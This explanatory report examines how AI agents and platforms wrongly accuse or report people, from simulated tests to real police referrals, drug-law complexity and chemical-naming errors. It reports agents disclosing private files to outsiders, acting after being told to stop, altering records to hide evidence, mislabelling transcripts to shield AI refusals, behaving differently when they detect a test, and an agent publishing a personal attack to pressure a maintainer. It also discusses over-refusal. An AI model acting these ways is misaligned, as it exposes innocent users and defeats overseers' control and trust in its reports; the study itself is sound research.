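Newer models still contact outsiders in simulations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder closing down his startup. The files listed a $35,000 "consulting fee" paid to Marcus personally. The company's lawyer had told him not to send investors a payout figure before she approved it. Marcus asked the agent to tell them the figure was $180,000.

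In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped send the notice. It then found a draft that subtracted the $35,000 and included a note not to mention a $217,000 figure to investors. It passed information from Marcus's files to the lawyer over Slack, a workplace messaging service. Marcus told it to stop taking actions, but later, while he was away, it wrote to tell investors not to rely on the notice.

The suspicion in this case was well founded, because the researchers had written the misconduct into the scenario. The same behavior would do harm if the suspicion were wrong. A real founder might have board approval for such a fee in an email account that the agent could not open. The files on the laptop would look much the same, and the agent would expose private records and accuse an innocent person of fraud. Lynch and colleagues argue that an agent in this position should refuse to help any further,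 since a refusal does less damage if the user is innocent. The behavior also broke OpenAI's published rules for its models, which forbid them to act as enforcers of laws or morality.

GPT-5.5 behaved very differently across runs of the same scenario. In 13 of 20 runs, it created or changed company records in ways that could hide the evidence. In another run it refused to send the notice, and elsewhere it exposed Marcus. A company's reviewers can at least write down a threshold for reporting and apply it to every case. An agent that responds to much the same evidence by hiding it, refusing a task or reporting someone has no stable threshold, so users can't easily predict what will trigger a report.

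Lynch and colleagues published no disclosure rate for the fraud scenario, but they did publish one for a scenario in which the agent worked inside a fictional AI company that was releasing a misleading safety result. The agent had raised the problem with managers, who told it to drop the matter. The researchers counted a disclosure only if the model itself sent, posted or submitted confidential information to outsiders without permission.

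Across 13 models with 20 runs each, this happened in 9 of 260 runs, or about 3.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 did it three times, six models did it once each, and the other six never did. These differences mean little with only 20 runs per model. Even for a model with no disclosures, the 95% confidence interval, calculated by the researchers' method, extends to about 16%.

The count also leaves out disclosures that a model arranged through a person. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. The model then gave a hesitant employee access to evidence and helped her word an innocent-sounding question for researchers at other companies, which she posted. It had warned her that she could be risking her job and that she did not have to act. An agent whose email is blocked can therefore still disclose information through a person, although that person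 makes the final decision.

A model may also give a false account of conduct that its own reasoning describes correctly. In a separate experiment, Lynch and colleagues had models judge transcripts in which another AI model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt stated that this label would help train such refusals out of future models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview chose the wrong label in 85.6% of cases. When the prompt attached the same consequence to the opposite label, it chose the wrong label in 16.7% of cases. In some of the reasoning, models acknowledged the refusal but rejected the correct label because of its consequence.

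These wrong labels protected an AI model and did not involve accusing anyone, so they are only indirect evidence about reports on people. But AI companies also use models to screen users' conversations, and the experiment suggests that telling such a model what will happen to flagged users could change whom it flags. A stricter description of "non-compliant" cut the same model's error rate from 85.6% to 6.7%, mostly because the model often declined to give a label.

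### How far to trust artificial scenarios

Most of this evidence comes from scenarios that researchers built to provoke bad behavior. They tried many, kept the ones that produced striking failures and adjusted the details to suit particular models. A rate of 3.5% in such a scenario can't be applied to ordinary office work, where agents rarely come across a hidden scandal and a manager who has ordered silence. Lynch and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank models.

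Models can also recognize a test. Some Petri scenarios contained giveaways, such as messages dated 2024 shown to models trained on later data. A model that blows the whistle because the situation looks fictional might behave more sensibly with real files, in which case the tests would exaggerate the danger.

Models can also behave better in a test because they recognize it as one. Anthropic decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of extreme scenarios, including one in which the model could frame someone for financial crimes (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model had often written that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust the results to reflect its behavior in real situations. In an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of blackmail in one scenario rose from zero to about 7% when researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognizing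 a test.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a study comparing how often models respect warnings in tests and in real use. Models that often reasoned about how they were being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. If the same is true of reporting people to the authorities, simulations may overstate how often agents accuse people but still give some indication of which models are more likely to do so. However, the study concerned warnings, and false accusations may depend on quite different features of a situation.

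The test categories that the same OpenAI post lists for its GPT-6.2 system cards include exposing sensitive data, exceeding permissions and misleading users. An unprompted report to the police could fall under the first two, but the post does not list it as a separate category. A developer measuring hallucinated suspicion would need scenarios like the clean-water one, where the files look suspicious but there is no crime, because a test in which every company is guilty cannot produce a false positive.

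Two incidents on the open internet are harder to dismiss as contrived. In the Philadelphia incident, Anthropic was running a test but had not set out to provoke a police report, and both the website and the murder were real. The other incident involved an autonomous agent built on OpenClaw, software that gives AI models broad permissions and tools. After a volunteer who maintained a programming library rejected the agent's code, it published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind, according to Lynch and colleagues. Both agents sent or published damaging material about real events or people without a researcher's script inviting them to, though neither reported its own user to the police.

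Good results in general safety testing did not prevent the Philadelphia tip. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* had rated the model "substantially more aligned than its predecessor". Tests for blackmail or sabotage would not necessarily reveal that a model will put invented information in a police tip form.

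## Misread context: real words or images with an innocent purpose

The Philadelphia tip was false because Claude made up a sighting. When someone misreads the context, the user really did type the threat or take the photograph, and the mistake is about why they did it. Checking the report against the record will not expose that mistake.

### Photographs for a doctor

The clearest known error of this kind involved photographs and predates today's chatbots. The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) describes a father in San Francisco, identified only as Mark, who photographed his toddler's swollen penis one Friday night in February 2021 to track the problem. A nurse asked the family to send pictures before a video consultation the next morning. Mark's wife texted several close-ups from his phone to hers and sent them to the clinic through its online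 message service. One of them showed Mark's hand. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, which quickly cleared the infection.

Mark's phone had also backed up the pictures to Google's servers, and a Google classifier flagged them. Hash matching would not be expected to catch a new family photograph, but Google had developed this classifier in 2018 to detect uncatalogued abuse images. Google trained it on both harmless and potentially illegal images so that it would ignore babies in the bath. A medical close-up is harder to classify because it may look much like an abuse image.

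Under Google's procedure, a human moderator then checks whether a flagged image meets the federal definition of child sexual abuse material. If the moderator decides it does, Google locks the account, searches it for more such material and reports the user to NCMEC's CyberTipline. Two days after taking the pictures, Mark received a notice that Google had disabled his account over "harmful content" that might be illegal. He appealed and explained the infection. A few days later, Google rejected the appeal without giving a reason.

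By then the San Francisco police were investigating Mark. An investigator served search warrants on Google and Mark's internet provider for his searches, location history, messages, documents, photos and videos. After examining the material, the investigator wrote that "no crime occurred". He tried to contact Mark, but Mark's email address and phone plan were both with Google and had shut down along with his account. Mark learned of the investigation in December 2021, ten months after the photographs, from a letter the police sent by post.

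Mark appealed to Google again and enclosed the police report. Google still refused, and later told him it was permanently deleting the account. He had lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photos, including the records of his son's first years. He considered suing but decided it was probably not worth the $7,000 it might cost. The police still had a copy of his data on a thumb drive, which he was trying to obtain when the newspaper published his story.

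Google stood by its decision. Its head of child safety operations said that reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photographs. A search of the account had also found a video, six months older than the photographs, of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark could no longer open the video to check, but he thought it probably showed his wife and son on a morning when the family had slept without pajamas.

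Google had consulted pediatricians so that its reviewers would recognize medical conditions in photographs. That training may have hurt Mark's case if reviewers expected redness and took its absence as a sign that the child was healthy. The video gave reviewers some new evidence, but if Mark is right about it, it showed another private family moment that they couldn't interpret correctly without knowing the family.

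A father in Houston went through much the same thing one day later. He had photographed his son's infection at a pediatrician's request, and a detective called him in for questioning that fall. He showed the detective his messages with the pediatrician, and the police quickly cleared him. Google did not restore his account either. The CyberTipline said it had alerted authorities to more than 4,260 "potential new child victims" in 2021, including both men's sons.

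Nobody knows how many similar cases there are. A technologist quoted by The New York Times thought there could be tens, hundreds or thousands more, since few people would want to publicize such an accusation. The digital rights group EFF cites figures from two companies that give some idea of the scale. LinkedIn manually reviewed 75 accounts reported to European authorities in the second half of 2021 and confirmed abuse material in 31. Facebook studied 150 accounts reported to authorities and found that 75% had shared the images without malice, for example out of outrage or as a tasteless joke.

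The two figures measure different errors, since LinkedIn's is about whether the files showed abuse at all and Facebook's is about why people shared them. A picture shared in outrage may still show a real child whom the police need to find, so a report can be worth making even when the sender meant no harm.

### What a violent sentence can mean

The range of innocent purposes is much wider for text. A user who types, "On Friday I'm going to burn the office down," could mean at least six things.

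| Meaning | What the writer is doing | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Declaring an intention to harm someone, whether or not it is sincere | The writer sent the words to the target or expected the target to learn of them |
| Plan | Preparing to do it | Steps outside the chat, such as buying fuel or visiting the building at night |
| Fantasy | Imagining it for its own sake, without having decided to act | The same scene again and again, with no preparation |
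| Fiction | Writing a story or playing a game | Invented characters, earlier drafts, requests about style |
| Venting | Letting off anger | An obvious trigger just before the message, and calmer messages soon after |
| Research | Trying to understand or prevent such attacks | A relevant job or course, and questions about many cases instead of one target |

These meanings can overlap, and a writer can move from one to another, as when a fantasy turns into a plan over several weeks. Someone may threaten a colleague without planning to act, and people with real plans may never threaten anyone. Someone with a real plan may also claim to be writing a novel, so the stated purpose of a request is evidence but not proof.

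The amount of detail alone is a weak guide to whether a threat is real. Novelists include plenty of it, and an angry person can name a weapon and a target in a single sentence. Facts outside the conversation are usually more useful, such as whether the target exists or whether the writer has contacted them. The police can look for such facts, but a company mostly can't. Referring an ambiguous case to the police may therefore be the only way to settle it, although this can send officers to an innocent person's home.

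Whether a report is a false positive also depends on what the company is trying to detect. An insincere threat is a correct detection if the company is looking for threats, but a false positive if it is looking for people who are about to commit violence. The cases that have reached the police are hard to classify partly because what companies try to detect doesn't always match what the law covers.

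### Reported users

The case of the Florida man whom OpenAI reported to the FBI has the most evidence from outside the chat. According to court records described in IBTimes UK's *'If I Can't Have Her, Nobody Can'*, he told ChatGPT that he would wait for his former girlfriend outside her gym with flowers and kill her if she rejected him. The sheriff's deputy who reviewed the case had his messages but not the chatbot's replies, and concluded that the messages showed "rehearsal and planning" and were not just emotional outbursts.

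The missing replies could have mattered, as in the Brazilian farmer's case, but deputies also visited the woman. She said she had found him controlling and feared his reaction to the breakup. He had kept contacting her from app-generated numbers after she blocked him, and she had saved screenshots of sexual and threatening messages. Detectives compared the screenshots with the ChatGPT records, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Analyst Sentenced After OpenAI Reported His ChatGPT Plans To Murder*.

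He pleaded guilty on August 13, 2026, to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and unlawful use of a communications device. The judge withheld adjudication, which spared him a felony conviction, and imposed the eight years' probation. The plea is strong evidence that the report identified real stalking and threats, but it doesn't establish that he would have killed her. He had told ChatGPT that he owned guns, but his lawyer said he owned none, so even a well-founded report may repeat things the user made up.

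The public evidence against the Florida woman who called Claude her diary is much thinner. Asianet Newsable's *‘I’m Going To Shoot Up The Sheriff’s’* cites the arrest report for the second of her two messages, which was sent at about 1:07 a.m. on September 27 and allegedly read in part: "This is 100% last chance I'm done. I got a new gun today." Business Today reports that a human reviewer judged the threat credible. *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem*, from the Polish broadcaster RMF24, reports that she denied any real intention to attack.

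The second message makes it less likely that she was only venting, because it came on a later date and mentioned a weapon. But she typed it into the same chat, and people can lie or exaggerate in a diary. Knowing whether she had bought a gun would help more than rereading the transcript, but that isn't clear from the published accounts of her arrest.

The woman was charged under Florida Statute 836.10, which makes it a felony to send, post or transmit a written threat to kill or injure someone, or to carry out a mass shooting or an act of terrorism, in a way that lets another person view it. The threat itself is the offense, so a person can be charged without having a weapon or a plan. McArthur (2022) found that police had used the same law to arrest at least two dozen children in Lee County, where the woman lives, since the start of 2020.

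Her case also raises the question of whether typing into a chatbot counts as sending a threat. She may have thought nobody would read the entries, but Anthropic's reviewers could, and Tom's Hardware suggests that their ability to do so may be enough under the statute. Her arraignment, the hearing where a defendant answers the charge, was due on November 2. No verdict is publicly known.

Even less is public about a case in San Antonio, Texas, where police arrested a 22-year-old man over messages on August 11 about a shooting at a nearby elementary school. Tom's Hardware describes the messages as part of an Anthropic AI chat. He faces a felony charge of making a terroristic threat, and WBAP's *Man Arrested After AI Chats Detail Alleged Plan To ‘Shoot Up Kids’* (2026) gives his bail as $250,000. The FBI alerted the local police, but it isn't clear how the FBI found out about the messages, so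 the company may not have reported him. The arrest and high bail don't show whether he had a plan, and no outcome is publicly known.

The San Francisco case shows why the absence of charges is just as hard to interpret. On August 14, the user told Claude that he had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights", according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Narc’d To The FBI After A Korean User Threatened To Bomb* (2026). Anthropic banned the account and told the police four days later. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* reports that the company warned police that the man "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic". But The American Prospect reports that Anthropic refused to show the police the messages, citing internal policy.

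The man later told a local newspaper that he had not been serious, though someone who had been serious would have good reason to say the same thing. As of September 4, the police had not arrested or charged him. They may have decided that he was harmless, or they may have had too little evidence to decide, since they had only the company's description of what he wrote.

Anthropic may have known more than it told the police. It has said that it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process" to catch escalation early. A long record could help the company distinguish a single outburst from a growing obsession, but it could also make an innocent person look worse if each earlier entry was a misreading, as may have happened with Mark's video.

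In the most recent case, on November 24, 2026, a South Korean man in his 40s told Claude that he would go to Anthropic's headquarters and blow it up, and that he would ship the explosives as cargo. Anthropic reported him to the FBI, which asked the Korean police for help. They traced his internet address to an apartment in Namyangju, near Seoul, and searched it on December 2 while a special forces unit stood by, but found nothing. The man told them he had been angry about Claude's answers and had sworn at it as a joke. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026) reports that the police decided there was no danger and ended the investigation at the scene.

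Venting explains this case well, because the message had an immediate trigger and the search supported the man's account. But finding nothing in his apartment can't rule out a plan at an early stage. The report was accurate about the threat, but it was probably a false positive if Anthropic's aim was to find people preparing a bombing. Korean police had not formally booked the man and were still considering whether they could charge him, because he wrote the threat to a chatbot rather than posting it in public.

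In both the San Francisco and Korean cases, the threats were aimed at Anthropic. People who are angry with a chatbot are likely to threaten the company that makes it, so AI companies probably receive a lot of venting about themselves. They also have reason to take it seriously, since their own employees would be the victims of any attack. Someone outside the company might judge such messages more calmly, but would need access to them.

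### A role-play that OpenAI did not report

In 2025, OpenAI staff disagreed over whether to report a Texas teenager, as part of a wider internal dispute about referrals. The Indian newspaper Mint, summarizing an investigation by The Wall Street Journal, reports that the boy would come home from school and ask ChatGPT to role-play a scene in which he shot his teachers and classmates. He uploaded photos of himself holding a gun, a map of his school and photos of cheerleaders he wanted to imagine killing. ChatGPT continued the role-play for hours, suggesting where he should enter the building and what to say when the police arrived.

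OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the authorities. Staff did not know of any violence by the teenager when the investigation came out.

One reason to treat the conversation as fantasy is that the boy presented it that way. A source recalled him writing, in effect, "let's fantasize about shooting up my school". But the school, the classmates and apparently the gun were real. A novelist would have little need for photographs of actual cheerleaders, and someone planning an attack might well want a map. Some of the tactical detail came from ChatGPT, so a reviewer would have to separate what the boy asked for from what the model added.

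OpenAI reported another student, at a high school in Tennessee, whose chats looked like preparation for a shooting. It may have reported this student and not the first because it distinguishes planning from role-play. That distinction is reasonable, but a user can get around it by describing a real plan as a game.

The lack of later violence doesn't prove that the decision about the Texas teenager was right. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten users who wrote such things would later attack someone. A company that reported none of them would look right nine times out of ten but still have missed a serious danger.

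In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI did not report the shooter to the police before the attack. Its software had flagged the user in June 2025, eight months before the shooting, for describing scenarios involving gun violence. According to Mother Jones (2026), company leaders decided that the case did not meet their threshold of "credible and imminent" risk. The case shows that someone whose conversation falls below the threshold can later kill people, but it doesn't show that a careful reader could have predicted this in June, or how many other users wrote similar things and never acted on them.

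### Why a wrong refusal costs less than a wrong report

A misread request ends in a refusal far more often than in a report to the authorities. For example, a user asks how to kill a computer process, and the model refuses because it takes "kill" literally. Researchers call this *over-refusal*. They measure it by giving a model harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones and counting how many it refuses.

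The result is a false-positive rate on examples researchers chose for their difficulty, so it usually overstates how often a model refuses ordinary requests. Interpreting it also requires a test with harmful requests, because a model that answered everything would have an over-refusal rate of zero.

An over-refusal rate doesn't measure how often reports to the police are wrong. A model can refuse a request based only on the harm an answer could do, whereas reporting someone requires a model or reviewer to judge the person. If a crime writer asks for working bomb instructions, the model may be right to refuse because someone else could use them, but reporting the innocent writer would be a mistake.

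A mistaken report also does far more harm than a mistaken refusal. A refused user finds out at once and can explain, rephrase the question or look elsewhere, and nobody else has to know. Mark did not learn for ten months that the police had investigated him. He had no chance to explain the photographs to them before they searched his data, and he did not get his account back even after they found no crime.

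A simple calculation shows how much this should raise the threshold. Let *p* be the probability that a case is dangerous, *B* the benefit of acting if it is, and *H* the harm of acting if it isn't. Acting does more good than harm on average when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, which means when

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

Suppose a wrong refusal does 1 unit of harm and a correct one prevents 99. Refusing is then worthwhile when the probability of danger is above 1%. Now suppose a wrong report does 1,000 units of harm and a correct one prevents 990, because it can stop an attack rather than just withhold an answer. Reporting is then worthwhile only when the probability is above about 50%. These numbers are hypothetical, and someone who thinks a correct report is likely to save several lives would replace the 990 with a much larger number and accept a lower threshold.

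A refusal also protects people less than a justified report does. The Florida man was already sending threats to his former girlfriend, and he could have continued even if ChatGPT had refused to discuss her. When a conversation is ambiguous, a model can ask what the request is for before anyone decides to report it. Asking takes very little effort, and the answer can supply the missing context. The user may lie, but a reviewer can compare the answer with the rest of the conversation.

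## Misidentified chemicals: how a legal substance can be taken for an illegal one

A user can explain honestly what a chemical is for, and a model can still conclude that having it is a crime. The mistake is then about the chemistry or the law. Anyone who calls a chemical illegal, whether a model or a human reviewer, has to answer five questions:

- Which substance is it?
- Does a drug law cover that substance?
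- Does an exemption apply to the product, or to the person who has it?
- Which country's and state's law applies, and on what date?
- What does the person intend to do with it?

Suppose a model answers each of five questions correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. It then gets all five right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). To get all five right 95% of the time, it would need about 99% accuracy on each.

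The 77% is only a rough guide to how often the final verdict would be correct, because some misidentifications don't change the verdict. A model that confuses heroin with fentanyl is still right that the drug is controlled. But if it mistakes a legal substance for a controlled one, it can read the law correctly and still accuse someone over a drug they never had.

### What US law covers

The main federal drug law is the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, which sorts drugs into five lists called schedules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025), a lower number means tighter restrictions, and Schedule I drugs have no accepted medical use. Examples in *Controlled Substance Schedules*, from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which enforces the act, include heroin and LSD in Schedule I, fentanyl and methamphetamine in Schedule II,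 and the sedative diazepam (Valium) in Schedule IV.

The same drug can be in different schedules depending on the product and its strength. Codeine itself is in Schedule II, but products with no more than 90 milligrams per dose are in Schedule III, and cough preparations with no more than 200 milligrams per 100 milliliters are in Schedule V.

Many entries also cover variants of a drug. A *salt* is the drug combined with an acid or a base. An *isomer* has the same atoms in a different arrangement. One list of stimulants in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) covers each drug "including its salts, isomers and salts of isomers". But the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) entries for the epilepsy drug lacosamide and the nerve-pain drug pregabalin each name a single mirror-image isomer. A model that learned a general rule about isomers from one part of the schedules could misapply it in another.

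The DEA's reference lists give only the parent chemical, and the agency warns that prosecutors can treat a substance as scheduled even if it is not listed. Some entries cover a whole chemical family. *119th Congress Public Law 26*, a 2025 law on fentanyl-related substances, lets the Attorney General publish a list of drugs that meet its definition, but a drug that meets the definition is illegal even if it is not on that list. The DEA can also put a new drug in Schedule I on an emergency basis with 30 days' notice. The order lasts up to two years and can be extended for a third.

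Chemicals that people use to make drugs fall under separate, looser rules. They include iodine, acetone and sulfuric acid, which all have ordinary uses. Acetone removes nail polish, for example, and car batteries contain sulfuric acid. Sellers have to record and report their transactions. Having such a chemical is a crime if the person knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, that someone will use it to make a controlled substance. Keeping a bottle of acetone in a garage for ordinary use is legal, but a model that relies only on finding acetone on a DEA list can mistake this regulated ingredient for an illegal drug.

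The DEA also keeps a list of laboratory supplies and equipment. The related penalty is aimed at distributors who sell these items to drug makers with "reckless disregard" for illegal uses. The list does not prohibit hobby chemists from owning them.

Exemptions can depend on the product or the person. The act does not cover alcohol or tobacco. The products that the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) exempts or excludes include some chemical preparations and veterinary implants that contain anabolic steroids. A patient can legally have a controlled substance with a prescription, and a researcher can work with one after registering with the DEA. The agency estimated in 2010 that 10% to 11% of all US prescriptions were for controlled substances, so even a correct identification is weak evidence of a crime. Someone who asks a chatbot about alprazolam (Xanax) may well have a prescription for it.

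### Substances that are on no list

A substance outside the schedules can still be illegal as a *controlled substance analogue*, roughly a close chemical relative of a Schedule I or II drug. USLegal's *Controlled Substance Analogue Law and Legal Definition* reproduces the statutory definition, which has three parts:

- a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of the scheduled drug;
- a similar or stronger stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect;
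- a person who claims or intends that the substance has such an effect.

It isn't clear whether a substance must resemble a drug in both structure and effect, or in only one of them. The Congressional Research Service describes the two as alternatives. A federal appeals court assumed in a 2018 ruling, quoted in Alexi's *United States v. Demott*, that both are required, but conceded that the wording was arguably unclear. An inactive compound with a structure similar to a drug's could count as an analogue if structure alone is enough, but not if the law also requires a similar effect.

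No numerical test defines "substantially similar" either. Brisson (2020) complains in *Ending the Creation of "Legal" Synthetic Drugs* that juries have to decide difficult questions of chemistry after hearing competing experts. Erowid, a website about drugs, reposts a note on a case in which a court threw out an indictment over alpha-ethyltryptamine before it reached a jury, because scientists disagreed on whether the compound's structure was similar enough to that of two scheduled drugs.

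The analogue rule also depends on purpose, because under the U.S. Code's *Treatment of controlled substance analogues*, an analogue counts as a Schedule I drug only "to the extent intended for human consumption". Courts may consider how the seller marketed and priced the substance, whether it is useful for its advertised purpose, and whether the defendant should have known that people would consume it. A label reading "not for human consumption" does not by itself prove an innocent purpose. But according to an appeals opinion on Justia, a legal website, the condition leaves room for legitimate uses. Buying a compound as a laboratory reference sample may be legal even when buying it to swallow is not.

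A chat can contain good evidence of what someone intends to do with a chemical, such as a question about doses. It is harder to tell from a chat whether the chemical is similar enough to a controlled drug to count as an analogue. A model that reports someone for having an analogue is in effect predicting, without any expert testimony, what a jury would decide after hearing two chemists disagree.

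Like the United States, Britain has schedules of named drugs, but its Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 also bans the supply of almost any substance for its mind-altering effect, whether or not it resembles an older drug. Alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines are exempt. Simple possession is not an offense under the act, except in prisons and similar institutions. *Salvia divinorum*, a hallucinogenic herb, was not a federally controlled substance in the United States as of January 2025, although states can set their own rules. A British shop that sold it as a drug would be breaking the 2016 act, but a customer who possessed it usually would not. A model can't determine whether a sale of the herb is legal without information about where its user lives.

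### An inhaler and a cough syrup

Methamphetamine comes in two forms that have the same atoms connected in the same way, but are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right glove. One is the powerful stimulant known as an illegal drug. The other, levomethamphetamine, has a much weaker effect on the brain and relieves a blocked nose. It is the active ingredient, under the name levmetamfetamine, in Vicks VapoInhaler, which is sold over the counter in the United States.

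Someone who reads "levmetamfetamine" on the inhaler's label might reasonably ask a chatbot whether it contains meth. A careless model might take the word for a misspelling of the illegal drug methamphetamine. A more sophisticated one might reason that levmetamfetamine is the mirror image of that drug, and therefore a different substance that no schedule covers. It would correctly conclude that the inhaler is legal, but for the wrong reason. According to DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2016), levmetamfetamine is a Schedule II substance because it is an isomer of methamphetamine.

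The inhaler is legal because a separate regulation excludes it. As of June 2026, the online version of that regulation, the eCFR's *Excluded substances*, lists the Vicks VapoInhaler by company and trade name, with 50 milligrams of the drug. The DEA updated the entry in 2016, after Procter & Gamble renamed the product and cut the amount from 113 milligrams. Another company's inhaler has its own entry. The exclusion does not cover the same chemical as a loose powder, so a model needs to identify the product as well as the chemical.

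Dextromethorphan, the cough suppressant in many over-the-counter syrups, is not a controlled substance under federal law, but its mirror image, levomethorphan, is a Schedule II opioid. Their names differ only at the beginning. Because the two molecules have the same structure apart from their handedness, a program that ignores handedness can't distinguish them.

### Hemp before and after December 11

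Hemp and marijuana are varieties of the same plant, and federal law separates them by how much THC they contain. THC is the compound mainly responsible for the high, and its most important form is delta-9 THC. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Federal Definition of Hemp* (2025) sets out the old and new rules. Since 2018, cannabis has counted as hemp, which is not a controlled substance, if delta-9 THC makes up no more than 0.3% of its dry weight. In November 2025 Congress changed the measure from delta-9 THC to total THC and capped finished products at 0.4 milligrams per container.

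For heavy products, the cap is much stricter than the old percentage limit. Under the old limit, a 4-gram gummy could contain 12 milligrams of delta-9 THC, if its whole weight counts as dry weight, and a packet of ten could contain 120. The new limit for the whole packet is 0.4 milligrams, which is 300 times less.

The change was due to take effect after one year, on November 12, 2026, but on September 2 President Trump signed a funding bill that postponed most of it to December 11 (Mondaq, *A Temporary Reprieve For Hemp-THC Products… But What Now?*, 2026). The postponement is a single sentence in the bill, which identifies the products it doesn't cover only by paragraph number (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). Those products contain cannabinoids (the family of compounds that includes THC) that the plant can't produce naturally. They became federally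 illegal to make or sell on the original date (Angell, *First Phase Of Renewed Federal Hemp Product Ban Takes Effect*, 2026).

On December 4, customers in Texas were stockpiling gummies that would become illegal under federal law a week later unless Congress acted, according to Texas Public Radio's *Texas hemp businesses hunker down ahead of federal THC ban* (2026).

Outdated training data can cause a model to get the legal status of these gummies wrong in two ways. A model whose data ended before November 2025 would still classify them as legal after December 11, which would be a false negative if the ban takes effect. If the data ended between November 2025 and the postponement, it would have given November 12 as the start of the ban, and for 29 days from that date the model could have misidentified a legal product as a Schedule I drug. This false positive would have come from correctly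 repeating an official account that had since gone out of date. The Congressional Research Service's December 2025 description still gives the one-year date.

State law doesn't change automatically with federal law. The Wisconsin Legislature (2026) explains that the state's definition of hemp still depends only on the concentration of delta-9 THC. The Austin police told Texas Public Radio that they would continue to apply Texas law and would let people keep a product if its packaging shows less than 0.3% delta-9 THC. The sheriff's office in the surrounding county said its deputies have no authority to make a federal arrest. So if the ban takes effect, an agent that reported a neighbor's gummies to the Austin police would be right about federal law but would be reporting to officers who don't enforce it.

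Some questions about hemp had no settled answer for a model to learn. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) until February 10, 2026, to publish a list of the cannabinoids that the plant can produce naturally and to clarify what counts as a container. The agency had published neither by September 3, according to High Times' *Trump Just Delayed the Hemp Ban*. The compound THCO does not occur naturally in the plant. Under the old definition of hemp, DEA considered it a controlled substance, but a federal appeals court held that it was legal hemp.

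### How a model gets the substance wrong

The simplest cause of confusion is an abbreviation with two meanings. The DEA uses DMT to mean dimethyltryptamine, a hallucinogen, but in the plastics industry it means dimethyl terephthalate, a raw material for polyester. PCP can mean phencyclidine, a street drug, or pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative used on utility poles. MDA can mean methylenedioxyamphetamine, an illegal relative of ecstasy, or methylenedianiline, an industrial chemical used to make polyurethane foam. A human reader could usually tell from the rest of the conversation which one a factory worker meant. A blocklist that only matches letters could not, and a model that had just read several questions about drugs might not either.

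One substance can also have many names. DEA's table gives four other names for the drug GHB, including sodium oxybate, its name as a medicine. The ingredient in the nasal inhaler appears as levmetamfetamine on one official page and as l-desoxyephedrine on another. A model that doesn't connect the names can miss a controlled drug or the exemption that makes a product legal.

Chemists avoid some of this with systematic names, which follow the rules of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) and describe a molecule's structure piece by piece. Software often uses SMILES instead, which represents a molecule as a line of text. For example, `C1CSS[C@H]1CCCCC(=O)O` is one form of lipoic acid, a dietary supplement. The letters are atoms, the digits show where a ring closes, and the @ sign marks the molecule's handedness. Changing @ to @@ would give the mirror image, and removing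 it would leave the form unspecified.

Language models can get small details wrong when they describe molecules. *MolErr2Fix* (2025) collects examples of these errors. One description identifies a molecule as the (R) form, which occurs in nature, when it is the (S) form. Another gives a molecule one acid group when it has three. A description with an error this small can match a different substance. Caffeine, for example, has only one more carbon atom and two more hydrogen atoms than theobromine, a milder stimulant found in chocolate.

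*Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (2026) sorted such errors by type. Models generated molecules from ten written descriptions, and another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the results. The errors included wrong handedness, missing parts, the wrong central framework and, less often, outright inventions. Models did best when they wrote systematic names, but only half of those answers were correct. Ten descriptions are too few for a reliable error rate, and the judge could make mistakes, but the list of error types is useful.

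A model can also identify a substance correctly but invent facts about it. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models in different academic fields, gives the example of a description saying a molecule is "used in perfumes" without any evidence. That error is harmless, but if a model invented a use in drug making and put it in a report, a reader who doesn't know chemistry would have little reason to doubt it.

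### Tests of chemical naming

The most recent of these tests is by Hu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *ChemInsight*. They asked ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, a set of questions and collected eight answers to each question. One part of the test had 50 simple questions, 30 of them about recognizing structures. Given a substance's common name, the models produced the correct systematic name in 44.5% to 78.8% of cases, depending on the model, and the correct SMILES in 29.4% to 56.6%. Human experts and ordinary chemistry software get almost all such questions right.

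*Chem-R* (2025) ran a harder version with slightly older models. It started from systematic names or SMILES and counted only exact matches. The tests also show how much better specialized software can do:

| Source | Task | General-purpose models | Specialized tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Common name to systematic name | 44.5% to 78.8% | Near perfect |
| Hu and colleagues | Common name to SMILES | 29.4% to 56.6% | Near perfect |
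| *Chem-R* | Systematic name to SMILES | GPT-4o 2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 33% | 70% |
| *Chem-R* | SMILES to systematic name | GPT-4o 0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 1% | 55% |

The very low scores in the last row probably exaggerate the problem, since a molecule can have more than one acceptable systematic name and an exact match allows only one. Scores also vary a lot between tests. STOUT, the specialized translation program in the *Chem-R* rows, got 55% of names entirely right in *Chem-R*, but a version of it got only 19% entirely right when translating in the same direction in *SpecMol* (2025). Neither figure can be used as a general error rate for chemical names.

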